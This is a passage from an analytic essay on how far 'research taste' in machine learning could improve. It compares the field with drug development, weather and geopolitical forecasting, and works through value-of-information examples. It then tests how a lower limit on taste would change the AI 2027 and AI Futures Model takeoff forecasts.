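Yet Scannell and Bosley note that drugs are more likely to fail in clinical development now than in the 1970s, despite enormous advances in the underlying science. If they are right that companies used up the diseases that had good laboratory tests, the remaining problems got harder faster than researchers' understanding improved. Something similar could happen in machine learning, where people also make the easiest improvements first. A forecast that assumes research taste improves with knowledge should allow for candidate ideas becoming harder to judge.

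### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is the best-known field with a calculated limit, traditionally put at about two weeks ahead. By a common rule of thumb, forecasts have gained about one day of useful range per decade. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that forecasts from current types of AI weather model stay skilful for about nine days.

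*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the number for that limit to a 1966 report, which found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. People usually credit the limit to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who in 1969 added a reason why better measurements might not help much.

In a simple chaotic system, each halving of the starting error extends the forecast by the same amount of time. Lorenz argued that in the atmosphere the smallest errors are in the smallest features, which change fastest, so each halving adds less time than the one before. To take invented numbers, if the first halving added four days, the second two, the third one, and so on, then no measurement, however precise, could add more than eight days. Studies with more realistic models have since put the limit of weather forecasting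 at roughly 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine learning weather model from Google DeepMind. They compared its forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020 with the actual weather. They then adjusted the starting conditions little by little, working backwards through the model, to make each forecast fit better. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in such data. They reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 of these cases, the starting conditions were adjusted to fit 32 days of weather, and the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

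But Vonich and Hakim chose these starting conditions after seeing the outcome, and nobody yet knows how to find them beforehand. Some of the adjustments must also have compensated for GraphCast's own faults, because the same starting conditions helped Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, much less. The largest drop in Pangu-Weather's average error was 21%, at four days, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the same point.

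In a follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so a better fit does not show whether the original error came from poor measurements or a poor model. They then brought in a second model, Pangu-Weather, and accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%, which suggests that at least part of the correction was real.

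Hassanzadeh and colleagues raise a deeper problem with using AI models to test the limit. These models learn from coarse data that leaves out small, fast features, so they lack the rapid error growth on which Lorenz's argument depends. They ran four official versions of Pangu-Weather, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With shorter steps, the model behaved more like the real atmosphere, because small errors grew faster, much as they do in physics-based models. But its skilful range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

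Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched real weather and not merely another run of the same model, so the atmosphere must be at least that predictable on large scales. This would be persuasive if they had fixed the starting conditions in advance, but they fitted them to the outcome. The result therefore shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month, but not that better measurements would have put it on that path. The two-week limit on single forecasts is less secure than it was, but forecasters don't yet have a way to use this result to beat it. They can already forecast further ahead by averaging many forecasts that start from slightly different conditions, which cancels some of the random error and extends skill to about 23 days.

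A different supposed limit on weather forecasting has proved wrong. Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast the weather from past data alone, and one estimate of the data required was 10³⁰ years' worth. AI models now rival physics-based ones after learning from about 40 years of data. The estimate applied only to searching the records for a day that closely resembled today, though people read it as a limit on prediction in general. Neural networks learn general patterns instead, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the coarse data helps too.

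### World events

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict from their argument about irreducible error that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools.

Human forecasters had more room to improve than the apparent randomness of politics suggests. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study of "superforecasters", the most accurate people in large forecasting competitions. They could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen, as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. So ordinary forecasters were far from any limit on prediction, though the superforecasters may have been close to one.

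AI systems have quickly caught up with the superforecasters. In February 2026, Metaculus, which runs forecasting competitions, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters on its continuously updated set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

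The competition is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches and says they can't establish that AI equals human forecasters. Winning one season also takes some luck. So does turning $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market, as the Preseen developer did. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, and the best few results among many traders will always look extraordinary.

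So far, the results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected AI to come close to trained humans without going far beyond them. We would see parity if both had reached the ceiling, but we would also see it for a few months if AI were passing the human level on its way up. The speed of AI's improvement makes the second explanation more plausible than it was a year ago. *Tetlock Among the Machines* adds that AI forecasters still make fixable mistakes, such as failing to read some web pages, which a system at its ceiling would not make.

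The evidence for a ceiling would be clearer if AI systems of very different designs levelled off at the same score despite better data and more computing power. If AI forecasters instead scored well above expert teams over several seasons, the argument for a ceiling would fail for this kind of question.

Even that would leave open the question of conditional forecasts, which matter most for research because a scientist choosing an experiment wants to know what will happen if she makes a particular change. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement and think that AI is still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

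### Which records apply to machine learning research

A field's record is a better guide to machine learning research if people in it can repeat tests, what they learn stays true, and they find out quickly when they are wrong. The table compares the four fields with the testing of new training methods.

| Field | Repeating a test | Stability of the system | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training settings | Cheap for small models, very expensive for the largest | High while the recipe stays the same | Hours to weeks |
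| Drug targets | Extremely expensive, with each new drug costing billions of dollars | High, because human biology hardly changes | Years |
| Weather | Impossible, but every day brings a new case | High, because the physics is fixed | Days |
| World events | Impossible | Low, because people and institutions change | Weeks to years |
| New training methods | Cheap for small models, very expensive for the largest | Moderate, because the standard recipe keeps changing | Hours to months |

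Training settings are the closest match and the best evidence that the limit is far away. Researchers used to guess these settings, and wrong guesses ruined large runs. Within a few years they could calculate them routinely, and they traced several of the remaining failures to causes such as depth or training length. This evidence applies only to questions where something stays constant as models grow, and nobody knows what fraction of research decisions are like that.

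The transformer studies come from machine learning itself and are the best evidence for a nearer limit, but they fall well short of establishing one. After five more years of work, the share of published ideas that succeeded was about as low as before. The moving baseline or inventors' overly generous tests of their own ideas could explain this. A team would learn much more by recording its predictions before running such a comparison.

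Drug development suggests that the limit is somewhere in between, at least for experiments that labs can't afford to repeat. One advance in understanding roughly doubled the success rate of the programmes it applied to, but most of those programmes still failed. Machine learning researchers get answers hundreds of times faster and can rerun small experiments at will, so they should be able to learn more from their failures than drug companies. The comparison fits best when a lab must commit to a very large run based on evidence from small ones.

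The record of weather forecasting is too weak to show that research taste is close to a limit. The limit on forecasting applies to predicting the path of one particular atmosphere, whereas a lab choosing a method cares about average results, which often remain predictable despite chaos. Labs can also choose experiments that are easier to predict, while forecasters can't choose their weather. The record does give good reason to distrust any calculated limit that assumes a particular way of making predictions.

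World events are the poorest comparison for machine learning experiments. Nobody can rerun an election, people react to forecasts, and what was true of one decade's politics may not be true of the next. Nobody has yet proven a ceiling on political forecasting, and even a proven one would be little evidence about training runs.

None of these records gives a figure for the predictable share of the variance in payoffs that an analyst could apply to machine learning. They justify a wide range, and a quarter to four fifths seems reasonable, though both ends are judgements. The lower end is a little above the 17% implied by the small test on unpublished ideas, and the upper end assumes that most research questions turn out to resemble training settings.

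Across that range, if payoffs follow a bell curve, the best possible chooser would gain between 1.7 and 3 times as much over random choice as a human with a selection correlation of 0.3. With the heavy-tailed payoffs used earlier and 10,000 candidates, the best possible chooser would make between about 2.7 and 14 times as much progress as that human. The uncertainty about how far understanding can raise the limit therefore matters much more if a few experiments produce most of the progress.

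A lab could narrow the range by borrowing a technique from AI forecasting companies, which rerun their systems on past questions using snapshots of old data. The lab would seal the records of several hundred finished experiments, including repeat runs to establish the noise ceiling, and test its best predictor on them every year. The predictor could use newer theory and newer experiments, but nothing that revealed the sealed results. If its score kept rising, the lab would know that some of the variation it had attributed to chance was predictable. If the score levelled off well below the noise ceiling while the predictor kept improving at other tasks, the lab would have its first direct evidence of a limit.

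## Counting what taste adds beyond picking winners

The limits calculated so far apply to picking experiments from a given list to get the largest payoff. Researchers also have to think of the experiments, design them, decide when to abandon a run and work out what the results mean. The difficulty of predicting payoffs limits some of these skills much less than it limits selection, so an estimate of headroom based only on selection is too low.

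### Proposing better candidates

In the bell-curve model, a researcher with a selection correlation of 0.3 saved about 1.9% on average by choosing among ten ideas, compared with 1% for a random pick. If each idea saved one percentage point more, her pick would save about 2.9%. To save that much with the original ideas, she would need a correlation of about 0.62.

AI models that predict experimental results about equally well can differ a lot in how often the changes they propose work. When Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would improve a score, 88% of Claude Fable 5.1's ideas improved it, compared with 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's. Fable 5.1's and Astra's predictions correlated about equally well with the results, at 0.64 and 0.62. Each model proposed only 48 such ideas. The models also wrote the code for their ideas, so part of the gap may come from coding skill.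 A model can also raise its success rate by suggesting safe changes with small gains.

Unpredictability also limits how much taste helps in proposing ideas, but less than it limits picking among them. Proposing a good idea is like picking it from all the changes anyone could make, so it also depends on foreseeing what will work. But this pool is enormous, and the top pick from a larger pool has a higher expected payoff. If predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with payoffs, and payoffs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the top prediction among ten candidates beats a random pick by 1.5 points on average, and the top one among a million beats it by 4.9. This exaggerates the benefit, because most conceivable changes are worse than the ones researchers bother to list. Some proposals, such as μP, a method for copying settings from small models to large ones, also make later experiments easier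 to predict.

### Why the likelier success can be the worse experiment

A lab may also run an experiment for what it will learn. The value of information is how much the lab can expect the result to improve its later decisions.

Suppose a lab about to start a large training run is considering two changes to the recipe, a small tweak and a redesign. Either one would cut the compute the run needs by 5% if it works and raise it by 5% if it doesn't, and the two effects add up. The tweak has a 90% chance of working and the redesign has a 40% chance. The lab has time to test only one.

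Without a test, the lab would adopt the tweak, which saves 4% on average, and leave out the redesign, which would lose 1% on average. If the lab tests the tweak, it can drop the tweak in the one case in ten where it fails. If the lab tests the redesign instead, it can adopt the redesign in the four cases in ten where it works, and still use the untested tweak.

| What the lab tests | Chance that the test succeeds | Average saving on the large run |
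|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 4.0% |
| The tweak | 90% | 4.5% |
| The redesign | 40% | 6.0% |

The redesign is the better experiment, although it is less than half as likely to succeed. A researcher who wanted the highest hit rate would test the tweak and get a quarter of the available benefit. If the tweak were certain to work, testing it would be worth nothing, because the lab would adopt it without a test.

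Noise can make a test worthless too. If the test gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, a failed test would lower the tweak's chance of working from 90% to 50%. At 50%, the lab does equally well adopting the tweak or leaving it out, so the lab gains nothing from the test. Testing the redesign would still add 1.5 points.

### Designing experiments that separate explanations

A researcher often wants an explanation that will guide many later decisions, and its value is hard to express as a percentage. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts how the statistician Dennis Lindley showed in 1956 that experiments can be compared by the information they should yield. The unit is the bit, which is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If the researcher was 90% sure of the answer, she learns only 0.47 bits on average, and if she was certain,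 she learns nothing. By this measure, the ideal hit rate is 50% when results are reliable.

An experiment can have an uncertain result and still teach researchers nothing useful. A coin toss is unpredictable, for example, but it provides no information about training. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) uses a formula in which the expected information is the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain if the researcher knew the right explanation. For a coin toss, these are equal, so the expected information is zero. Choosing the experiment with the most uncertain result is therefore safe only in special cases. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) gives the example of experiments that all have the same amount of noise.

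The researcher expected experiment F to save 1%, but it lost 1%. Suppose she thinks two explanations are equally likely: F needs a lower learning rate, or it throws away information that the model needs. She can distinguish them by rerunning F at half the learning rate. F should save 1% if the learning rate was the problem, and lose 1% again if it discards information. Running F on a larger model wouldn't help if she would expect another loss under either explanation.

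If the noise in one comparison has a standard deviation of 1 point, she will draw the wrong conclusion about 16% of the time, so she learns about 0.37 bits. Averaging four comparisons would cut the error rate to about 2% and give her 0.84 bits. If she instead finds a setting where the two explanations' predictions differ by four points rather than two, a single comparison gives her the same 0.84 bits, so in this case good design saves three quarters of the computing power.

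Seed noise limits how much she learns from each run, but she can often design the experiment around it. She only needs explanations that predict different results, so she doesn't have to foresee F's payoff. Design stops helping when nobody can work out what an explanation predicts without running the experiment.

### The fewest experiments that could settle a question

A researcher can learn only so fast, however well she designs her experiments. Suppose exactly one of a million equally likely explanations is right and each experiment gives a yes-or-no result. A series of *k* results can come out in 2^*k* ways, and each explanation must correspond to a different series for her to tell them all apart. Nineteen results give 524,288 possible series, which is too few, and 20 give 1,048,576. She therefore needs at least 20 experiments to be sure of finding the right explanation, and 20 are enough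 only if each one rules out about half of the remaining explanations.

Now suppose that 10% of the results are wrong at random. The uncertainty about whether a given result is wrong is

−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits

so a result carries at most 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. Engineers use the same formula for the capacity of a communication line that garbles some of its signals, a connection that *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) sets out. A million equally likely explanations amount to 19.9 bits of uncertainty, and 19.9 divided by 0.53 is about 38. According to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022), roughly this many questions on average are both necessary and sufficient to make the chance of error very small when the list is long. A lab that accepted a 10% chance of settling on the wrong explanation could bring the average down to about 34, by the bound in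 *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023).

If a human research programme took 400 experiments to find the explanation, its headroom was therefore about 20 times with clean results, or about 10 times with 10% errors. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* found that running two solutions and comparing their scores on held-back training data identified the one that did better on the final test only 72.2% of the time. If 28% of results were wrong, each result would carry at most 0.15 bits, so the search would take about 135 experiments and the headroom would be only about 3 times. That error rate comes from small competition tasks, and a lab with better tests might have a much lower one.

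The limit also depends on counting only yes-or-no results, but a training run produces much more information than that. An experiment with 1,000 equally likely and clearly distinguishable outcomes would provide almost 10 bits, so two such experiments could in principle settle the question.

Prior knowledge lowers all these numbers. If earlier work has ruled out all but 1,000 of the explanations, the minimum falls from 20 clean results to 10, and from about 38 noisy ones to about 19. A good hunch also helps. If one explanation has a 50% chance of being right and the others share the rest equally, the researcher needs about 11 clean results on average, or 21 noisy ones. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes Horstein's method, which uses such knowledge by always asking the question that splits the remaining probability in half.

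Headroom also falls if the knowledge shortens the human programme. If humans start from 1,000 explanations and take 100 experiments, the headroom is 10 times with clean results and about 5 times with noisy ones. If they start from a million and take 400 experiments, but an AI could narrow the list to 1,000 just by reading existing papers, the AI's advantage would be up to 40 times with clean results, or about 21 times with noisy ones.

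### Stopping hopeless runs early

Suppose 20% of a lab's runs produce useful results, and a good observer can recognise the other 80% as failures a fifth of the way through. Stopping them at that point reduces the average compute per run to 36% of a full run (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2), so the lab can start about 2.8 times as many experiments with the same chips. If the observer also wrongly stops one good run in five, the lab still gets about 2.4 times as many useful results as before.

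Unpredictability limits the skill of judging when to stop a run less than it limits picking winners in advance, because the observer has already seen part of the result. She can stop a failing run even if nobody could have predicted the failure. She will do badly when the important differences appear late, as when a new method learns slowly at first and then overtakes the old one. Zhao and colleagues, who gave forecasters the first fifth of each training run, point out that tests of AI research agents include the decision to stop or continue but never measure it separately.

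Running a small pilot experiment is another way to drop bad ideas without using much compute. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested two predictors that chose which experiments an AI research agent would run. The first only read the plans, the code and earlier results, while the second could also run pilots. The agent's average score rose from 0.684 without a predictor to 0.711 with the first and 0.729 with the second. With either predictor, the agent took about 15 hours to reach the score it had reached in 24 hours without one.

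However, the gains from stopping early and choosing well overlap. If the lab could stop every failure at the first step, it would get five times as many useful results. If it chose only experiments that succeed, it would also get five times as many, but it would have no failures to stop. Multiplying the two gains would count the same wasted runs twice.

### Drawing more from results already in hand

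Interpreting a finished experiment doesn't require foresight, so it isn't limited by the difficulty of predicting payoffs. It is limited by how much information the results contain, and noise reduces that amount. Researchers often use only part of this information. Someone training a model on nine languages might record only the average error, which fell slightly after she filtered the data. If she checked each language separately, she might find that the filter had improved the model in eight languages and made it much worse in Zulu.

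AI models seem to learn from their own results during a project. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi 3 repeatedly changed a model's training data and predicted each new score before seeing it. Their forecasts became more accurate after the first few tests. But each model did each task only once, and scores may simply be easier to predict late in a project, when changes tend to have smaller effects.

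### Whether enough taste would make experiments unnecessary

Kokotajlo makes the strongest claim about learning from old results. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* treats research taste as the skills that determine how much someone learns per experiment. With enough taste, he writes, "you don't need to do experiments at all", because you can infer everything you need for the next design from experiments people have already done.

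In the search through a million explanations, this means that past results already contain all 20 bits. For some questions they nearly do. With μP, for example, a lab can choose a large model's learning rate using only small runs. But for an architecture nobody has built, existing results are probably compatible with many outcomes. If two explanations fit every past result equally well, more thought may show that one is simpler, but only an experiment for which they predict different results can show which is right.

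Oliver Sourbut, an AI researcher, imagines someone inhumanly fast who reasons better than anyone else and has as much general knowledge as the rest of the world combined. He argues that this person would choose better experiments and finish sooner, but would still have to run some to discover anything new. He says researchers develop taste, or a feel for informative experiments, by seeing many of them, mostly in their own field, and that this feel goes out of date as the field moves on. He tentatively believes that extra thinking brings sharply diminishing returns until new results arrive.

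He accepts that people can gain some experience second-hand, from textbooks, lab records and interviews, and that anyone with a perfect simulation could experiment inside it. But perfectly simulating a training run would take as much computing as the run itself, so simulation is little help here.

Sourbut is more convincing than Kokotajlo on whether experiments are necessary, but he doesn't estimate how many are needed. Someone who needed 20 experiments where other people needed 400 would still be exploring, and would have an enormous advantage. His point about experience matters more for how quickly taste can improve. If taste comes from seeing results, a lab that is short of chips can't keep improving it by thinking alone. As Sourbut acknowledges, AI systems have an advantage here because many copies can share everything they observe.

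### Training on many results and running only the informative experiments

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed an approach between these positions in his reply to Kokotajlo. A lab would train AI models to predict the results of experiments, both small and large. It would then use the predictions to estimate each candidate experiment's value of information, skip those whose results were already certain and run those valuable enough to justify the resources. An AI could practise on tens of thousands of experiments, which no human could easily do, and get clear feedback from the results. Greenblatt says he has no strong view on how much difference better taste would make.

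In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) built something close to this. They trained a small language model on 497,056 logged runs of programs that AI agents had written for 17 machine learning competitions. The model reads a program and a description of the data, and predicts what the run would print, including error messages and the final score. It was right for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best larger model without this training.

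An agent then used these predictions to choose among four candidate programs at each step. It ran the chosen program only if the prediction was uncertain or exceeded the best score so far. Skipping the other runs saved 30% to 40% of the running time, with no clear loss of quality. In a separate test, Ko and colleagues gave uncertain candidates a bonus, so the agent didn't always pick the one with the highest predicted score. The agent's solutions then beat 45.4% of the competitions' human entries on average, compared with 38.6% without the bonus. In their main comparison, though, the gap was only about two points, which could easily be due to chance.

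These results support Greenblatt's idea, but only for a narrow kind of work. More than half of the logged programs crashed, so the model partly learned to spot bugs, which is closer to coding than to taste. As Sourbut's view of taste would suggest, its accuracy fell to 53.3% on three competitions that Ko and colleagues left out of its training.

Even a weak predictor can save a lot of computing power. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* describes an agent that proposes ten changes at a time, predicts which will work best and runs only that one. Although its predictor was not much better than chance, the agent considered 3.2 times as many candidates as an ordinary agent and reached its best performance in a sixth of the running time. That gain is much larger than the one Foster and colleagues found, but it comes from only five tasks. Bansal and colleagues conclude that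 predictions can help a lab decide what to run first but "cannot yet replace running the experiments".

### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies with the same skills, thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee at their company, while the supply of chips grew only at its usual rate. Most said the main obstacle would be the time experiments take to run, and they thought overall progress might be 2 to 20 times faster.

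They disagreed widely about how much the copies could get out of limited computing power. In the table, the figures for design and scale cover the experimental part of a project, and those for allocation cover the whole project.

| Researcher | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of people and chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% faster | 5% faster | 20% faster |
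| 2 | Less than 1.5–2 times | More than 1.5–2 times | About 1.5–2 times |
| 3 | 2–4 times | 10 times | 10–100 times |
| 4 | 2–5 times | "Massively" faster | Little difference |
| 5 | 10–15% faster | 15–20% faster | 5% faster |

One interviewee said that noisy data limit how good anyone can be at choosing experiments, and that many people are already excellent at it. Another thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, so the copies might gain a lot by finding more of the best ones. There was also doubt about relying on small experiments, since some methods work only at large scale. For example, training on human feedback improves GPT-3 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2.

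The interviewers spoke to five people they already knew, so the sample is small and unrepresentative. Forethought says they probably best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The copies in the scenario were no more skilled than the people they replaced, so the estimates show what these researchers expected from far more thinking about each experiment, and superhuman taste might add more.

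A forecaster also can't multiply one researcher's estimates together to get an overall speed-up. Researcher 3's lowest estimates for design, scale and allocation multiply to 200, but the same researcher expected 60 years of progress to take three years, a speed-up of 20.

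## Putting a limit on taste into a forecast of AI progress

A limit on taste changes a forecast only if AI systems reach the limit before the forecasted event. Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast is a good test of how much the limit matters, because they published enough of their arithmetic for others to rerun it with a lower one.

### A lower limit in the AI 2027 forecast

The forecast supports *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and improve enormously within about a year. The forecast describes several levels of AI researcher. A superhuman AI researcher can do everything the best human researcher does, but 30 times faster, and an AI company can run 30 of them for every human researcher it employs. A superintelligent AI researcher is also far better at research than any human. Its lead over the best human researcher is twice that person's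 lead over the median researcher, measured in doublings of ability. Artificial superintelligence is far better than the best human at every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that superhuman AI researchers would improve AI software 25 times as fast as humans alone. In one of their calculations, thinking 30 times as fast gives a factor of only 7, because the supply of chips stays the same. Running more copies gives a factor of 3, and making everyone as good as the best researcher gives 2.5. They then cut the total by about half because the copies share blind spots.

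Further speed-ups come from taste. Their survey put the best researcher's taste at 3.25 times the median researcher's. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the speed-up rises from 25 to 250. They multiply this by 8 for full superintelligence, which gives 2,000. The forecast therefore needs taste about 80 times the best human's (2,000 divided by 25). Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the limit is at least 1,000 times, which matters here only because it is too high to constrain the forecast.

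If the best possible taste were only twice the best human's, the speed-up could not rise above 50. How much this limit would delay progress also depends on how much work remains. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that humans alone would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, and another 95 years to reach superintelligence. Dividing these times by a speed-up that rises steadily from 25 to 250 in the first stage and from 250 to 2,000 in the second gives 0.30 and 0.16 years, which match their published medians. The table shows the same calculation with the speed-up held constant once taste reaches its limit.

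| Limit on taste (multiple of best human) | Highest speed-up | Years from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 50 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 250 | 0.7 |
| 80 or more | 2,000 | 0.5 |

A limit of 2 makes this stage take about five times as long, but a limit of 10 adds less than three months. Limits of 100 and 1,000 give the same forecast. With heavy-tailed payoffs and 10,000 candidates, the range suggested earlier for selection alone was 2.7 to 14 times the best human's progress. This stage would take 1.8 years with a limit of 2.7 and 0.6 years with a limit of 14.

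The calculation assumes that an AI with limited taste could still become superintelligent in other ways. Strictly, such an AI could not meet Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, which requires a large lead in every skill. The ratios between the rows are more reliable than the years, because the 95-year estimate has an 80% interval of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland say that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. Another of their methods, which multiplied separate guesses for each advantage of AI researchers, gave a speed-up of 417 instead of 25, and they rejected it because it felt too high. They are also very uncertain about where the speed-up would level off, but say they put little effort into the question because the story would be much the same if it levelled off at 1,000. A speed-up of 1,000 would still require taste 40 times the best human's, so their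 reasoning doesn't cover a limit on taste of 2 times the best human's.

### Do differences between people show that the limit is distant?

Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the limit is distant because minor differences between people already go with large differences in taste. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* guesses that the best researchers have perhaps ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile. An AI could differ from a human brain a thousandfold in size or experience, and have a different design, so it would be surprising if its taste were only ten times better than the best researchers'.

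Kokotajlo and Lifland also use Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something can be expected to last about as long again as it already has. The Great Pyramid, for example, will probably last for millennia more. They apply the same reasoning to human ability and guess that the best achievable level could be about as far above today's top researchers as those researchers are above their ordinary colleagues. They compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore, and they call the guess "highly speculative".

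The observed differences may be partly luck. Suppose 100 researchers have identical taste and each runs 20 experiments with the heavy-tailed payoffs used earlier (a log spread of 1.5). The luckiest researcher's total payoff would typically be about four times the median, which is more than the survey's ratio of 3.25. With 500 experiments each, the ratio would fall to about 1.4. Few researchers have led that many large experiments, so people who judge colleagues by their results could easily mistake luck for taste.

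Resources and reputation could widen the gap further. A researcher with one famous success may get more chips, stronger colleagues and first choice of projects, which make another success more likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite differences in salary, but pay depends on reputation and rival offers as well as on taste. A lab could check for luck by splitting each researcher's past experiments into two random halves and seeing whether the same people lead in both. To separate taste from resources, it would have to give everyone the same budget and problem.

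I expect real differences would remain after these corrections, but even large ones are weak evidence about the maximum. In darts, a casual player might average 40 points with three darts and a top professional about 100, although their brains and arms are much alike. The highest possible score is 180, less than twice the professional's average. That limit comes from the board, so studying the players would not reveal it. Irreducible uncertainty would limit taste in the same way, because it comes from the experiments rather than from whoever chooses them.

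The argument gives good reason to reject a limit exactly at the level of the best human, because such a limit would be quite a coincidence. This is the only part of the argument that Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are confident in. The argument gives much less reason to rule out a limit of two or three times the best human's taste.

### How the AI Futures Model extends the human range

In December 2025, Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI research year by year. Lifland explains the reasoning in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The model calculates research effort by multiplying research taste by experiment throughput, which depends on coding labour and the chips available for experiments. Someone with five times the taste gets five times as much research effort from the same experiments.

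The median researcher at the company has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile, about 3 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by the cube root of 3.7, or about 1.55. In the model, AI systems move up the same scale as they improve, and past the top of the human range. If nothing limited taste, the steps would be as follows, taking the 99.9th percentile as the best human.

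| Taste (multiple of best human) | Standard deviations above best human | Standard deviations above median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 18.8 |

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, questioned this extrapolation. He wrote that he had no idea whether someone 9 standard deviations above the median could find research ideas 50 times as good (3.7 cubed). The model puts a superintelligent AI researcher at about that level, two further gaps of 3 standard deviations above the best human, so Kwa's doubt applies to one of the model's main milestones.

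Lifland replied that the model does include limits on taste, so growth is slower than exponential in practice, although an exponential is a good approximation around the human range. He also cited a survey of 12 people, whose answers implied that taste rises about as much per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. The ratio of the two rates was 1.01 for an assumed population of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for one of 100.

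This is some support for the curve within the human range, but it can't show what happens at 9 standard deviations above the median, a level that fewer than one person in a billion billion would reach on a bell curve. Including a limit is also not enough to answer Kwa, because the result depends on where the limit is. The modellers say that limits usually have little effect on progress up to superintelligence, so their usual settings must put the limits too high to slow most of that progress.

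A much lower limit could easily go unnoticed. If taste stopped abruptly at twice the 99.9th-percentile level, the limit would affect fewer than one researcher in 400,000, and everyone else would fit the model's curve just as well. A gradual limit would be easier to see, since it would make the top researchers differ less in taste. But detecting this would take good measurements of many researchers' taste, and a dozen people's impressions are not enough.

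The same curve also makes an earlier estimate look too high. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggested that with 1,000 or a million Earths, somebody would have about ten times the taste of our best researcher. Suppose each Earth has 10,000 researchers, an invented figure. The best researcher across 1,000 Earths would then have about 1.9 times the taste of the best on one Earth, rising to about 3 times across a million Earths and about 7 times across a trillion. A heavier tail would raise these figures, but the model doesn't use one.

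Kwa also suspected that the model gives too little weight to the best human researchers. It averages taste across the company's researchers, but a few excellent people may set the direction for everyone else. If so, companies already benefit more from their best researchers' taste than the model estimates, and replacing everyone with AI copies of the best researcher would add less. Lifland agreed that it would be reasonable to combine people's taste differently.

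In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, which publishes the model, added ways to forecast when AI will automate coding, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their work. A limit on taste well above the human level would hardly affect that date, but it could greatly change what happens afterwards.

### When better taste speeds up its own improvement

AI systems with better taste could improve AI software faster, and better software could give the next systems better taste. Whether this loop accelerates depends on two numbers, which Lifland calls *M* and β. If AI software becomes ten times as efficient, taste improves by a factor of 10^*M*. But that tenfold gain in efficiency requires multiplying the total stock of past research by 10^β.

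At Lifland's median settings, *M* is about 0.248 and β is about 0.315. A tenfold gain in software efficiency then multiplies taste by 1.77, so research goes 1.77 times as fast. But the next tenfold gain takes 2.07 times as much research as the last, so it takes about 17% longer (2.07 / 1.77 ≈ 1.17) and the loop slows down.

If *M* were larger than β, each gain would arrive sooner than the last. A taste-only singularity is a run of progress in which successive doublings of research speed keep getting faster through better taste alone, without more chips or better coding. The ratio of one doubling's length to that of the doubling before it is

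2^(β/*M* − 1)

which is about 1.2 at the median settings. *M* exceeded β in 38% of simulations. In 17%, each doubling took no more than about 0.7 times as long as the one before, which is roughly the pace in the AI 2027 forecast.

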